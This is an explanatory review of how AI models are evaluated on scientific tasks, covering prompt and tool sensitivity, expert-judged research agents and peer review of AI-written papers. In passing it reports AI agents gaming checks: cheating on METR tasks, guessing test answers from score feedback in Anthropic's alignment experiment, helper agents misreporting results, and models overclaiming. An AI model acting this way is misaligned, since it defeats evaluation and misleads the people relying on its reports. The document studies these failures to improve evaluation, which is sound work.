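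Because the tasks are this realistic, they have no answer key, like the expert-judged projects in a later section. Three language models marked the work from 0 to 10, where 8 means a scientist would accept it with minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the three judges, came first with an average of 8.04, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 7.62.

| Judge | Average for GPT-5.6 Sol | Average for Claude Opus 5 |
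|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |

Both of the other judges put Claude Opus 5 slightly ahead. Brueckner and colleagues removed the models' names from the work, but a model may still favour its own style of writing. They say the top of the ranking is unresolved. No scientist marked any of the work, so we don't know whether a scientist would accept work that these judges gave an 8.

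Some of their other findings depend less on the judges. For example, 47.9% of the runs produced no file. A written answer was enough for some requests, but a user who asked for a cleaned dataset and got only a description of one would see that the file was missing. The judges also marked 31.4% of the assessments for overclaiming, meaning that the model claimed more than its work supported. This rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 68% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

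Each model tried each request only once, so K-Bench can't separate requests a model handles reliably from those it got right by luck. Weak statistics are common in this field. Only about 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reportedly used statistical methods to compare models. Some scenarios in Song and colleagues' test have as few as five questions, a sample so small that the results can be nearly meaningless. A model that gets three of five right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

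Jung and colleagues did better by calculating the smallest gap between two models that their 268-question test can reliably detect, which is about 0.037 in F1. The rise from o3-deep-research's 0.337 to GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.411 is twice that and probably reflects real progress. But GPT-5.1's lead of 0.003 over Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the answer blocked could easily be chance.

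## Changing the prompt, the tools and the budget

When Jung and colleagues hid the published review from OpenAI's research agent, its score fell by a third. Other experiments also keep the model fixed and change its set-up, such as the tools, the wording of the prompt or the time limit. Such experiments help explain why testers disagree, because many testers try only one set-up.

### Counting virus sequences

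The clearest case is *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents can retrieve records from NCBI Virus, a public American website where virologists look up genetic sequences. Its benchmark, VirBench, has 120 queries, for example how many Lassa virus sequences researchers collected in Africa between 2020 and 2025. A query typically sets six conditions, such as host, place, date and sequence length. The team found each correct number by hand on the website. Agents had to return exactly that number, and they tried each query three times.

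The team then repeated the test with gget virus, a free program it had written to reproduce the website's filters. The program is deterministic, so the same request to the same database always gives the same result. The team told the agents in the new prompt to install the program and also gave them a manual.

| Agent | Correct without gget virus | Correct with gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
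| Biomni (also runs on Claude Sonnet 4) | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

Without the program, Claude Sonnet 4 failed about five times out of six, so someone who tried one query at random might well have reported that Claude can't retrieve viral data. When the prompt mentioned the program, Sonnet 4 succeeded more than nine times out of ten. That made Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, slightly better than GPT-5.5 without the program.

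The first tester might not have noticed the failure, though. Luebbert, one of the researchers, describes in a 2026 post for Anthropic how the team asked Sonnet 4 three times for a set of Ebola sequences from the start of the 2014 epidemic in West Africa. It returned 106, 15 and 5 sequences, when the correct number was 266. Someone who saw only the first answer would have had a dataset of plausible size and no obvious sign that 60% of the sequences were missing.

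The researchers then used each set to estimate when the viruses last had a common ancestor, which helps date the start of an outbreak. The complete set gave January 2014. The set of 106, which had no sequences from Guinea, gave April 2014, and one of the smaller sets gave 1922. A virologist would question 1922 but might believe April 2014. Unless testers already know the answer, a single attempt can mislead them in either direction.

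Repeating the request would have exposed this error. Nasri and colleagues measure the consistency of an agent's answers as 1/(1 + σ/μ), where μ is the average of the three answers and σ is their standard deviation. Three identical answers score 1, and Sonnet 4's three answers score just under 0.5. But repetition doesn't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. GPT-5.5's average consistency was 1.00, yet nearly 9% of its answers were wrong.

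### How much of the gain came from the tool?

The gain is so large that the program must explain most of it, but the comparison favors gget virus. The team took the correct numbers from the website and designed gget virus to imitate it, including its odd conventions. For example, one query asks for influenza sequences from Korea. Three records qualify, but their location field is empty, and "Korea" appears only in the name of the virus. An agent that sensibly searched by location would miss them, whereas gget virus also searches the name.

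With the program, an agent mostly has to turn an English request into the right command and report the result. Agents still sometimes failed, most often because they filtered the correct results again and made a mistake. The 92.8% result is good evidence that a laboratory can get reliable counts from Sonnet 4 with the program, but it doesn't show that Sonnet 4 can navigate the database without it.

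The Claude and GPT agents could also install public Python packages in both versions of the test. GPT-5.5 found gget virus by itself in one of its 360 runs, and that run gave its only correct answer in three attempts at that query. For these agents, "without the tool" meant "without being told about the tool", so the two versions differed partly in the prompt.

The limited budget may also explain some failures. The Claude and GPT agents had at most 25 turns, and each piece of code had to finish within two minutes. Without gget virus, an agent usually downloads records in batches of up to 1,000, and the database has more than 1.5 million influenza A records. Many queries need only a fraction of these records, but downloads often stopped partway. We don't know how Sonnet 4 would have done with an hour per query.

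The scores also have smaller problems. An agent passes if it returns the right number of sequences, even if they are the wrong ones. Some queries have a correct answer of zero, so a search that fails silently can pass. The team also reran or excluded runs that crashed or gave no readable number. This removed 16 of the 360 runs in which GPT-5.5 worked without the program, and counting them as failures would lower its score from 91.3% to about 87%.

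Luebbert thinks the benefit of programs like gget virus could soon approach zero as agents get better at using messy websites. The benefit has already shrunk from 76 percentage points for Sonnet 4 to 8 for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 had only 9 points left to gain. Gget virus eliminated about 97% of GPT-5.5's errors, compared with 91% of Sonnet 4's, so it was still very useful to the best model.

### Different software and different scoring

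VirBench also tested two harnesses. Sonnet 4 scored 16.9% in the team's own simple harness and 22.5% in Biomni, an agent built for biomedical research. Chance could explain the difference, and Biomni did slightly worse when both harnesses had gget virus. Replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.7 in the simple harness raised the score by 66 points.

Harnesses can matter far more than that. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other companies' models, but the higher one is more relevant to somebody who will use Astra with those features.

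Testers can also get different results from the same attempts by changing the scoring rule. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and said the figures were not robust.

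Suppose a model honestly solves 50 of 100 tasks, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the tester excludes the tasks the model cheated on. Counting cheating as failure is best for deciding whether to trust the model with work, but it may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those 20 tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible.

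A model's score depends on how many correct answers the scoring rule requires. For *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times. GPT-4o solved about 47% of the questions if most of the answers to a question had to be right, 36% if 90 of the 100 had to be right, and 30% if all 100 did.

Meincke and colleagues add that, on the strictest rule, GPT-4o did not do significantly better than random guessing, which they put at 25% because each question has four options. That comparison is too harsh, because someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never get a question right 100 times in a row and would score close to zero. Only someone who guessed once per question and repeated that guess every time would be expected to score 25%.

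### Does the wording matter?

In 2023, trivial changes to a prompt could greatly change a test result. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) varied only the format of prompts, such as the spaces and separators, and compared the best and worst formats for each of 53 tasks. For GPT-3.5, the gap was 6.4 percentage points on the median task and 56 on the most sensitive one. For LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, the gaps were 17 and 88 points.

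The gap between the best and worst formats grows as researchers try more of them. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. A scientist who types a question in the ordinary way tries only one format, which is unlikely to be the worst.

More recent models are still sensitive to wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They introduced typos, missing spaces and similar faults into the questions, and the worst kind of fault lowered Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-5 was given minimal time to think, so it might have scored higher on its normal settings. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only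 once, and they acknowledge that some of the variation may be random.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded problems without changing the answers, for instance by making them more polite or addressing them to a chef. Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, but it got every wording right for only 38.2% of them.

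But this second figure is close to pass^k, the chance of succeeding every time. The study's three benchmarks averaged about 20 rewordings per problem. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version would get the original and all 20 rewordings right only 34% of the time. Phi-4's score of 38.2% is compatible with a success rate of around 95% on a typical wording.

Thakur and colleagues also find that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, but this is partly because a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points. Some of the rewordings may also be faulty. In the paper's main example, Phi-4 replies that it doesn't have enough information to add up the thickness of four books. The part of the reworded problem that the paper prints doesn't give the thickness of any book, and if the rest doesn't either, Phi-4 was right. Another language model approved the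 rewordings, and the researchers haven't compared its judgements with people's.

In a series of reports from the Wharton School, Meincke and colleagues tested some of people's theories about how to talk to a model. In the first report, GPT-4o did about equally well overall whether the prompt said "please" or "I order you". On individual questions, however, the two prompts' scores could differ widely, by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. With 100 attempts per prompt, chance can't plausibly explain gaps that large, but nobody could have predicted which prompt would work better on which question.

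The second report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), tested the popular instruction to "think step by step". It improved the average score of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13.5% and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7%. For models that already reason before they answer, it changed scores by about 3% in either direction and made responses take 20% to 80% longer. The baseline was an instruction to answer without any thinking. Many models reason a little by default, so some of the improvement may come from removing that instruction.

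The third report, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), tested tips of up to a trillion dollars and threats to punch the model or kick a puppy. None of these reliably helped. One prompt hid the question inside an email about shutting the model down, and Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes responded to the email instead of the question. Scores on single questions rose by as much as 36 points or fell by as much as 35. These swings are less convincing than those in the first report, because with only 25 attempts per question for each prompt and thousands of comparisons, chance alone would produce some large differences.

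The models in the Wharton tests are all old now, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording. Still, the results suggest that wording usually matters much less for an average over hundreds of questions than for a single question. An expert tester may have only a handful of questions, so wording can strongly affect the result. The tester can also easily credit a new prompt with a success that was luck. If a model succeeds half the time with either wording, a tester who tries each once will see the first fail and the second succeed a quarter of the time. Even ten attempts with each wording would reliably detect only a difference of around 60 percentage points or more.

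### Good instructions or hidden answers

An expert's prompt may help the model use knowledge it already has (elicitation), or it may supply the key idea that the model was supposed to come up with (leakage).

A laboratory might want a model to work out the structures of unknown compounds. A chemist could tell the model to check that its proposed structure has the right mass, which is elicitation because the advice applies to any compound. But if the chemist also mentions that the compound probably contains a seven-membered ring, and finding the ring is the hard part, the chemist has solved most of the problem for the model.

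Whether something counts as leakage depends on the purpose of the test. Giving a model the DNA beside Anthropic's unusual enzymes is fair in a test of whether it can recognise a repeat array, but not in a test of whether it would have found one. A virologist who wants accurate counts can tell an agent about gget virus, but doing so would spoil a test of whether the agent can find a suitable program by itself.

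The way to separate the two is an ablation, which means removing one ingredient at a time and running the test again. Suppose the chemist runs the model on this compound 100 times with each of four prompts, and gets these results:

| Prompt | Successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 10 |
| Question and advice to check the mass | 30 |
| Question and hint about the ring | 75 |
| Question, advice and hint | 80 |

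The full prompt raises the success rate from 10% to 80%, but without the hint the rate would be only 30%. A fair report would give 30% as the model's success rate with good instructions, and 80% as its success rate with help from a chemist who had already spotted the ring. The table also shows why the order of removal matters. The advice adds 20 points without the hint but only 5 with it, so removing it from the full prompt isn't enough to measure its value.

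Another check is to use the same prompt on new compounds. Good advice should still help, but a hint about one compound's ring should be useless or even harmful for most others.

Experts can also leak an answer without meaning to, especially in a conversation. A chemist who knows the structure and replies "are you sure about step three?" has told the model where its mistake is. To prevent this, testers can have someone with the same expertise who doesn't know the answer write the prompts. They can also fix all follow-up messages in advance, such as "please check your work", and send them whether or not the first answer was right.

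Nasri and colleagues didn't run a full ablation of this kind. An interesting follow-up would give the agents only the name of gget virus, or only a page of notes on the website's odd conventions. If Sonnet 4 did nearly as well with only the notes, its main problem would be that it lacked knowledge about the database. If it still did badly, it would probably need a program to do the retrieval.

### A two-by-two test

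A laboratory can test whether prompts or tools are holding a model back by running the same tasks with a plain prompt and an expert prompt, each with and without tools. Here is a made-up set of success rates.

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 20% | 50% |
| Expert prompt | 30% | 80% |

A tester who tried only the top-left set-up and one who tried only the bottom-right would reach very different conclusions, and neither could explain why. The full table shows that tools help more than the expert prompt does, and that the two work better together. The expert prompt adds 10 points without tools and 30 with them, perhaps because it explains when to use each tool. VirBench's comparison is close to one between the top-left and bottom-right cells, because the agents that were told about gget virus also got a manual for it.

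Each cell needs the same number of attempts per task and the same limits on time and money. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on a single attempt in both the top-left and bottom-right cells. If the laboratory tries each task once in the first cell and ten times in the second, and counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, it will report success rates of 20% and 89%. The expert prompt and the tools would appear to have caused the difference, when it came entirely from the extra attempts.

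The laboratory will also need more tasks than it might expect. With 100 tasks, one attempt at each and success rates near 50%, chance typically moves the score in each cell by about 5 points. The extra 20 points from combining the expert prompt with the tools is calculated from all four scores, so chance typically moves it by about 10. Using the same tasks in every cell reduces this variation, because a hard task tends to be hard in all of them.

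A statistically insignificant difference between two prompts doesn't prove that they are equally good. The design in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tests models on the American law school admission exam, handles this well by testing whether scores under different prompts are within two percentage points of each other. The prompts include one that casts the model as an expert instructor and one that allows only a single letter as the answer. A laboratory could choose a similar margin before it starts, based on how big a difference would change its decisions.

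The expert should write and improve the prompt on tasks that aren't in the final test. Otherwise the result will be too high, even if the expert is honest, for the same reason that an automated system's best experiment looks better than it is. If 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 50% and their errors are independent, the highest of their scores on 50 tasks will average about 63%.

The expert will probably also read the failures and add instructions to prevent them, some of which will help only on those tasks. This may have slightly affected VirBench, whose team repeatedly revised the gget virus manual to make it easier for agents to follow. If the team made revisions after seeing mistakes on the 120 queries, the scores with the program are somewhat higher than they would be on new queries.

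A simple solution is to set aside, say, 20 of 70 tasks for improving the prompt, then run the final version unchanged on the other 50. The plain prompt needs care too, because any expert's prompt would look good compared with a single clumsy question. The laboratory could collect first attempts from five scientists who haven't used the model much and average their results.

Readers also need enough detail to repeat the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends publishing the exact prompt template, the settings that control randomness, the order of the questions, the number of prompt versions and the rule for combining their scores. The number of versions is especially useful, because a success rate of 63% is less impressive if it was the best result from 20 versions.

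### Too little effort or too much

A tester who puts too little effort into getting good results may conclude that a model is harmless or useless when it is neither. White nearly made this mistake with GPT-4 before he tried connecting it to tools. The mistake is most serious in tests for dangerous abilities, because someone else may try harder after the model is released. Testers looking for such abilities have good reason to use expert prompts, good tools and a generous budget, even if few users would do the same.

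A team can also put too much effort into a test. A team that spends weeks adjusting prompts, building special tools and correcting the model along the way may get a success that nobody else could reproduce. If an expert also supplied the key idea, the result may not even show that the model can do the task. A university that bought the model because of such a result could reasonably feel misled.

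Both problems are smaller if the testers report the plain result as well as the best one. But the plain result isn't always realistic. A virologist who needs counts every week will soon hear about gget virus, so Sonnet 4's 16.9% is a poor guide to what that person would get. It may be about right for an occasional user who has never heard of the program.

In tests of dangerous abilities, the best result can also be hard to interpret, because a specialist's prompt may contain knowledge that a novice with bad intentions wouldn't have. A model that succeeds only with such a prompt may save other specialists a lot of time but help novices very little. Ablations can show which parts of the prompt the model needs, but not whether a novice could provide them.

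## Whole research projects judged by experts

Most research questions have no answer key, because nobody knows the answer yet. An expert in the field has to read the finished work and judge its quality. This can take days for each project, so these evaluations cover few cases, and the results depend heavily on who the judges are and what they see.

### Two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an AI agent. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would review submissions to NeurIPS, a leading conference to which they had submitted their own. The team calls this method a shadow evaluation.

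One question was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new records differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that could detect such a drop without the correct answers and wouldn't be triggered by harmless changes in the data. The other question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers set during training.

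Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different developers. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and full internet access. It could also get its drafts reviewed by a separate copy of the model and three outside AI tools. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the original deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no scientific help.

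The engineering went well, although most of the colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers, but the original authors clearly rejected both.

| Criterion | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
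| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model can't improve the alarm. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, knew from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but he called the general conclusion "a huge leap". The agent also proposed a simpler alarm that uses only the model's predictions. Nguyen thought this alarm copied published methods, and it did much worse on real changes in data than on artificial ones.

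The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. It trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. A model that had only picked up cheerful vocabulary would score well. The reviewer, David Africa, did find one result significant, which was that a model could take on the style of a misbehaving model without behaving badly.

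Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. The copy of the model that reviewed their work never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although the work needed better data or a new approach. They did drop attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

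### What two rejections can support

As in First Proof, the unpublished questions controlled for contamination. The agents could therefore have full internet access, as a human researcher would, without the filter that the Cochrane tests needed. Contamination was still possible, because an author's drafts might have reached a model's training data, as Mestre suspects his did.

The verdicts alone are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent with a 50% chance of writing an acceptable paper would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, and two failures don't rule out even a 75% success rate with much confidence. Leading machine-learning conferences reject 70% to 80% of submissions, so two papers by people would often both fail.

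Both papers scored well below the level for acceptance, and both reviewers were confident and found similar faults. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent did better in finding a real dataset to work with, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again made no new contribution. The faults therefore don't seem peculiar to Claude or OpenClaw, although we can learn little about other questions from a second run on the same one.

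The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Africa added a note, which he said he wouldn't put in a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". The agent had never seen that paper. The TabPFN brief also required an alarm that depends on features specific to models like TabPFN, so an accurate alarm that worked equally well on any model would not have met the brief.

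Kirgis and colleagues disclose, as a possible bias, that several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They also published the reviews, and they invite other experts to judge the agents' work. A stronger test would give independent specialists the human paper and the agent's paper without saying which is which. The original authors can't be the judges in such a test, because they would recognise their own paper.

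I would expect newer models to do better, but these results don't tell us by how much.

### The paper that passed peer review

A year earlier, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) described an AI system that had apparently done what these agents couldn't, by writing a paper that passed peer review. It is one of the two systems that Luo and colleagues tested for selective reporting.

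The system generated about 40 ideas, and people chose the three most promising. It then carried out each of the three several times, and people picked the best paper for each idea. The team sent these three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

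Nobody edited the text, code or results, so it's fair to say the system wrote the paper. But people made two rounds of choices before any reviewer saw it. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it does so. They don't report how many complete papers they chose from, so we can't calculate a success rate.

The workshop's standard was also much lower than the one Nguyen and Africa applied. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. If each of three papers had an independent 70% chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", also welcomed negative results, which suited a paper reporting that a new training method hadn't helped. The agents in the shadow evaluation also got largely negative results, but they were aiming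 at a conference that expects a substantial contribution.

The team's own review was harsher than the workshop's. The team found a misleading description of the method, wrong statements about the figures, and an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data, which can let a model score well by remembering examples. It concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

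In March 2026, *Nature* published a fuller account, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, by Lu, Lu and colleagues. Its evidence from human peer review still came from the same three submissions. A different system, Intology's Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, but people helped prepare the paper and answer its reviewers.

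### How far reviewers agree

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Acceptance therefore depends partly on luck, and a developer who submits many papers is more likely to have at least one accepted by chance.

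Lu and colleagues used the 2021 results to check their Automated Reviewer, a language model that reads a paper and recommends acceptance or rejection. They report that it performs about as well as human reviewers, but it makes very different mistakes.

| | Human reviewers | Automated Reviewer (2025 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% |
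| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that a reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers that it would reject. Random guessing would score 50%. Both reviewers score 66%, but the automated one is far more lenient. Lu and colleagues use the automated reviewer to show that the AI Scientist's papers improve with newer models. That trend may well be real, since a lenient reviewer can still tell better papers from worse ones. Their finding that recent papers approach workshop standard is less secure, because it depends on the reviewer's threshold for acceptance.

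Human reviewers let poor papers through too. Suppose a developer submits ten papers that one committee would reject, and each has a 17% chance of being accepted by another committee. If the decisions are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one paper is accepted. The chance would be lower for ten clearly bad papers, because the 17% rate is based on rejected papers that include many near misses.

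AI judges also disagree with one another. The two that Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared passed very different numbers of papers but ranked the developers' agents in the same order. The sample was small, so this is only modest evidence that rankings are more reliable than pass rates.

Hiding who wrote a paper removes one source of bias, but it doesn't make reviewers look more closely. The workshop reviewers praised the AI Scientist's clear presentation of its negative result, and the team's summary of their comments doesn't mention the overlapping data, which was a fault in the code. One reviewer, who scored the paper 6, ticked a box saying they had quite likely missed central parts of it. Good writing makes it easy to assume the work behind it is sound.

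Bad writing can have the opposite effect. Africa and Nguyen both said they struggled to work out what mattered in the agents' papers, so the same research might have scored somewhat higher with better prose. None of these studies measured the effect of writing by giving different reviewers plain and polished versions of the same paper.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do. In the shadow evaluation, the AI reviews mentioned the most serious faults but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents treated all the faults as about equally important.

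### Ideas before and after the work

Judging a project before anyone has carried it out is harder still. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a Stanford team recruited over 100 language-technology researchers to write research ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' and only slightly less feasible. These ratings don't show whether the model's ideas would lead to better research, because no one had carried them out.

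The same team then tested whether those ideas led to better research (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*). They gave each of 43 researchers a random idea within the researcher's chosen topics. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24 of the ideas, and people had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on their projects, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

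| Rating | Model ideas: proposal | Model ideas: finished project | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four ratings. The human ideas had higher final scores, but that difference could be due to chance. It is statistically significant on most ratings if all 181 reviews count separately, but four or five reviews of one project aren't independent evidence about the quality of model ideas. When each project counts once, none of the final differences is significant. The safe conclusion is that the model's early advantage disappeared.

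The reviewers' comments suggest why. With only a proposal to read, they often assumed the method would work. Once they had the results, they could see that it barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run. Some of the model's proposals had also included expensive studies with native speakers or other experts, which impressed reviewers. The researchers replaced these studies with automatic scoring in six projects, but leaving those six out didn't change the main finding.

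The researchers seem to have treated both groups fairly. Reviewers gave the two groups nearly identical marks for code quality and for how faithfully the researchers had followed the ideas. However, all the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, and the model used to write ideas dates from 2024.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model read recent papers and proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper, and other agents then tried to run all 415 of them. Judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, so the models can produce many worthwhile experiments. But only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models were less good at choosing which experiment to run. The study could not show that a model's first choice did better than the experiment it wrote down first.

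Language models rather than people judged these experiments, and two of the three judges were also among the six models being tested. The study therefore suggests that choosing between ideas may still be a weakness, but it is a less reliable measure of how good the ideas are.

### Where the projects go wrong

Two shadow evaluations are too few to show which faults are common. A larger study, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used 100 tasks built from published work in seven scientific fields. Agents received the background and the unresolved problem, but not the method or the result. Eight combinations of model and harness tried each task once, for a total of 800 runs.

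Every run had six stages: planning, searching the literature, carrying out the work, analysing it, writing it up and reviewing the report. Experts read complete records, including code and data, and grouped the failures they found, which occurred in all six stages, into 45 patterns. An agent might report a result that its own code didn't produce, or describe a method it never ran. Fei and colleagues trace most of these failures to a lack of self-checking: agents don't compare what they wrote with what they found, revise it when the two disagree, or ask whether their approach was sound.

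This only partly matches the shadow evaluation. The TabPFN agent noticed when its ideas failed and checked its helpers' results, but it didn't start again with a better approach. Perhaps agents are better at catching a wrong number than at recognising a bad plan.

The study by Fei and colleagues can't really show whether the weakness lies in the models or the harnesses, because no model ran in more than one harness. Six models ran in Claude Code, and the other two each ran in a different harness. Fei and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in the models because the same patterns appear in all eight combinations. But they didn't test a harness that forced an agent to check its report against its files, which might help a lot.

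An AI judge labelled most of the runs, because reading 800 records by hand would have cost too much. To check it, Fei and colleagues compared its labels with those of experts on 50 runs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge matched the experts on 92.1% of decisions about whether a run showed a given pattern. Two judges would often agree by chance, because most patterns are absent from most runs. The reported kappa of 0.75 implies that chance agreement was about 68%. A simpler AI judge, which saw only the transcript and not the agent's files, had a kappa of 0.53.

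The three experts reached an agreement of 0.85 with one another, but only after refining the definitions together over five rounds. New reviewers would probably agree less at first. Failures of judgement, which caused the two papers in the shadow evaluation to fail, were also harder for the experts to label consistently than contradictions between a report and its code.

### A high score that didn't carry over

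Agents can do much better when a research problem comes with a score to improve. In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude worked on how a weak model can teach a stronger one to recognise the better of two chat responses. This is a problem in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes the results.

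The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means the strong model reaches its full ability. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could be right 80% of the time, a score of 0.23 would mean about 65% and a score of 0.97 about 79%.

Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing a forum and an automatic scoring service, reached 0.97 after five more days and cost about $18,000. The difference is large, but the humans spent 14 person-days and the agents spent 45 agent-days. The agents chose their own hypotheses and experiments, but people gave each copy a different vague starting point. Without these starting points, the copies soon settled on the same ideas.

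The experiments used small open models. When Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4, one of its production models, the improvement was only 0.5 points and not statistically significant. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code. The Decoder reports that Anthropic attributes this to the agents' tendency to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they work with. Anthropic tried only one simple way of evaluating the production model, so the method might still have some benefit for that model. But a company that judged the method by the 0.97 result alone would have been badly misled.

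The agents also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it used that answer and ignored the weak teacher. Another worked out the test answers by submitting different guesses and watching how the score changed. An automatic score can reward these tricks, but an expert who read the method would see that the weak teacher was no longer being used.

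## Randomised trials with people

The agents in the previous section worked almost alone, but most scientists who use a model use it as a helper. They want to know its uplift, or how much more they achieve with it than without it. A model's own score doesn't measure uplift. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of laboratory questions correctly. Experts who would score 85% unaided may gain nothing from it. Novices who would score 30% with a search engine could gain 50 points by copying every answer, but they may gain less if they ask the wrong question or overrule the model when it is right.

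*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet. On biology problems that people can solve at a computer, the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a model's score would often have overstated what people achieved with it.

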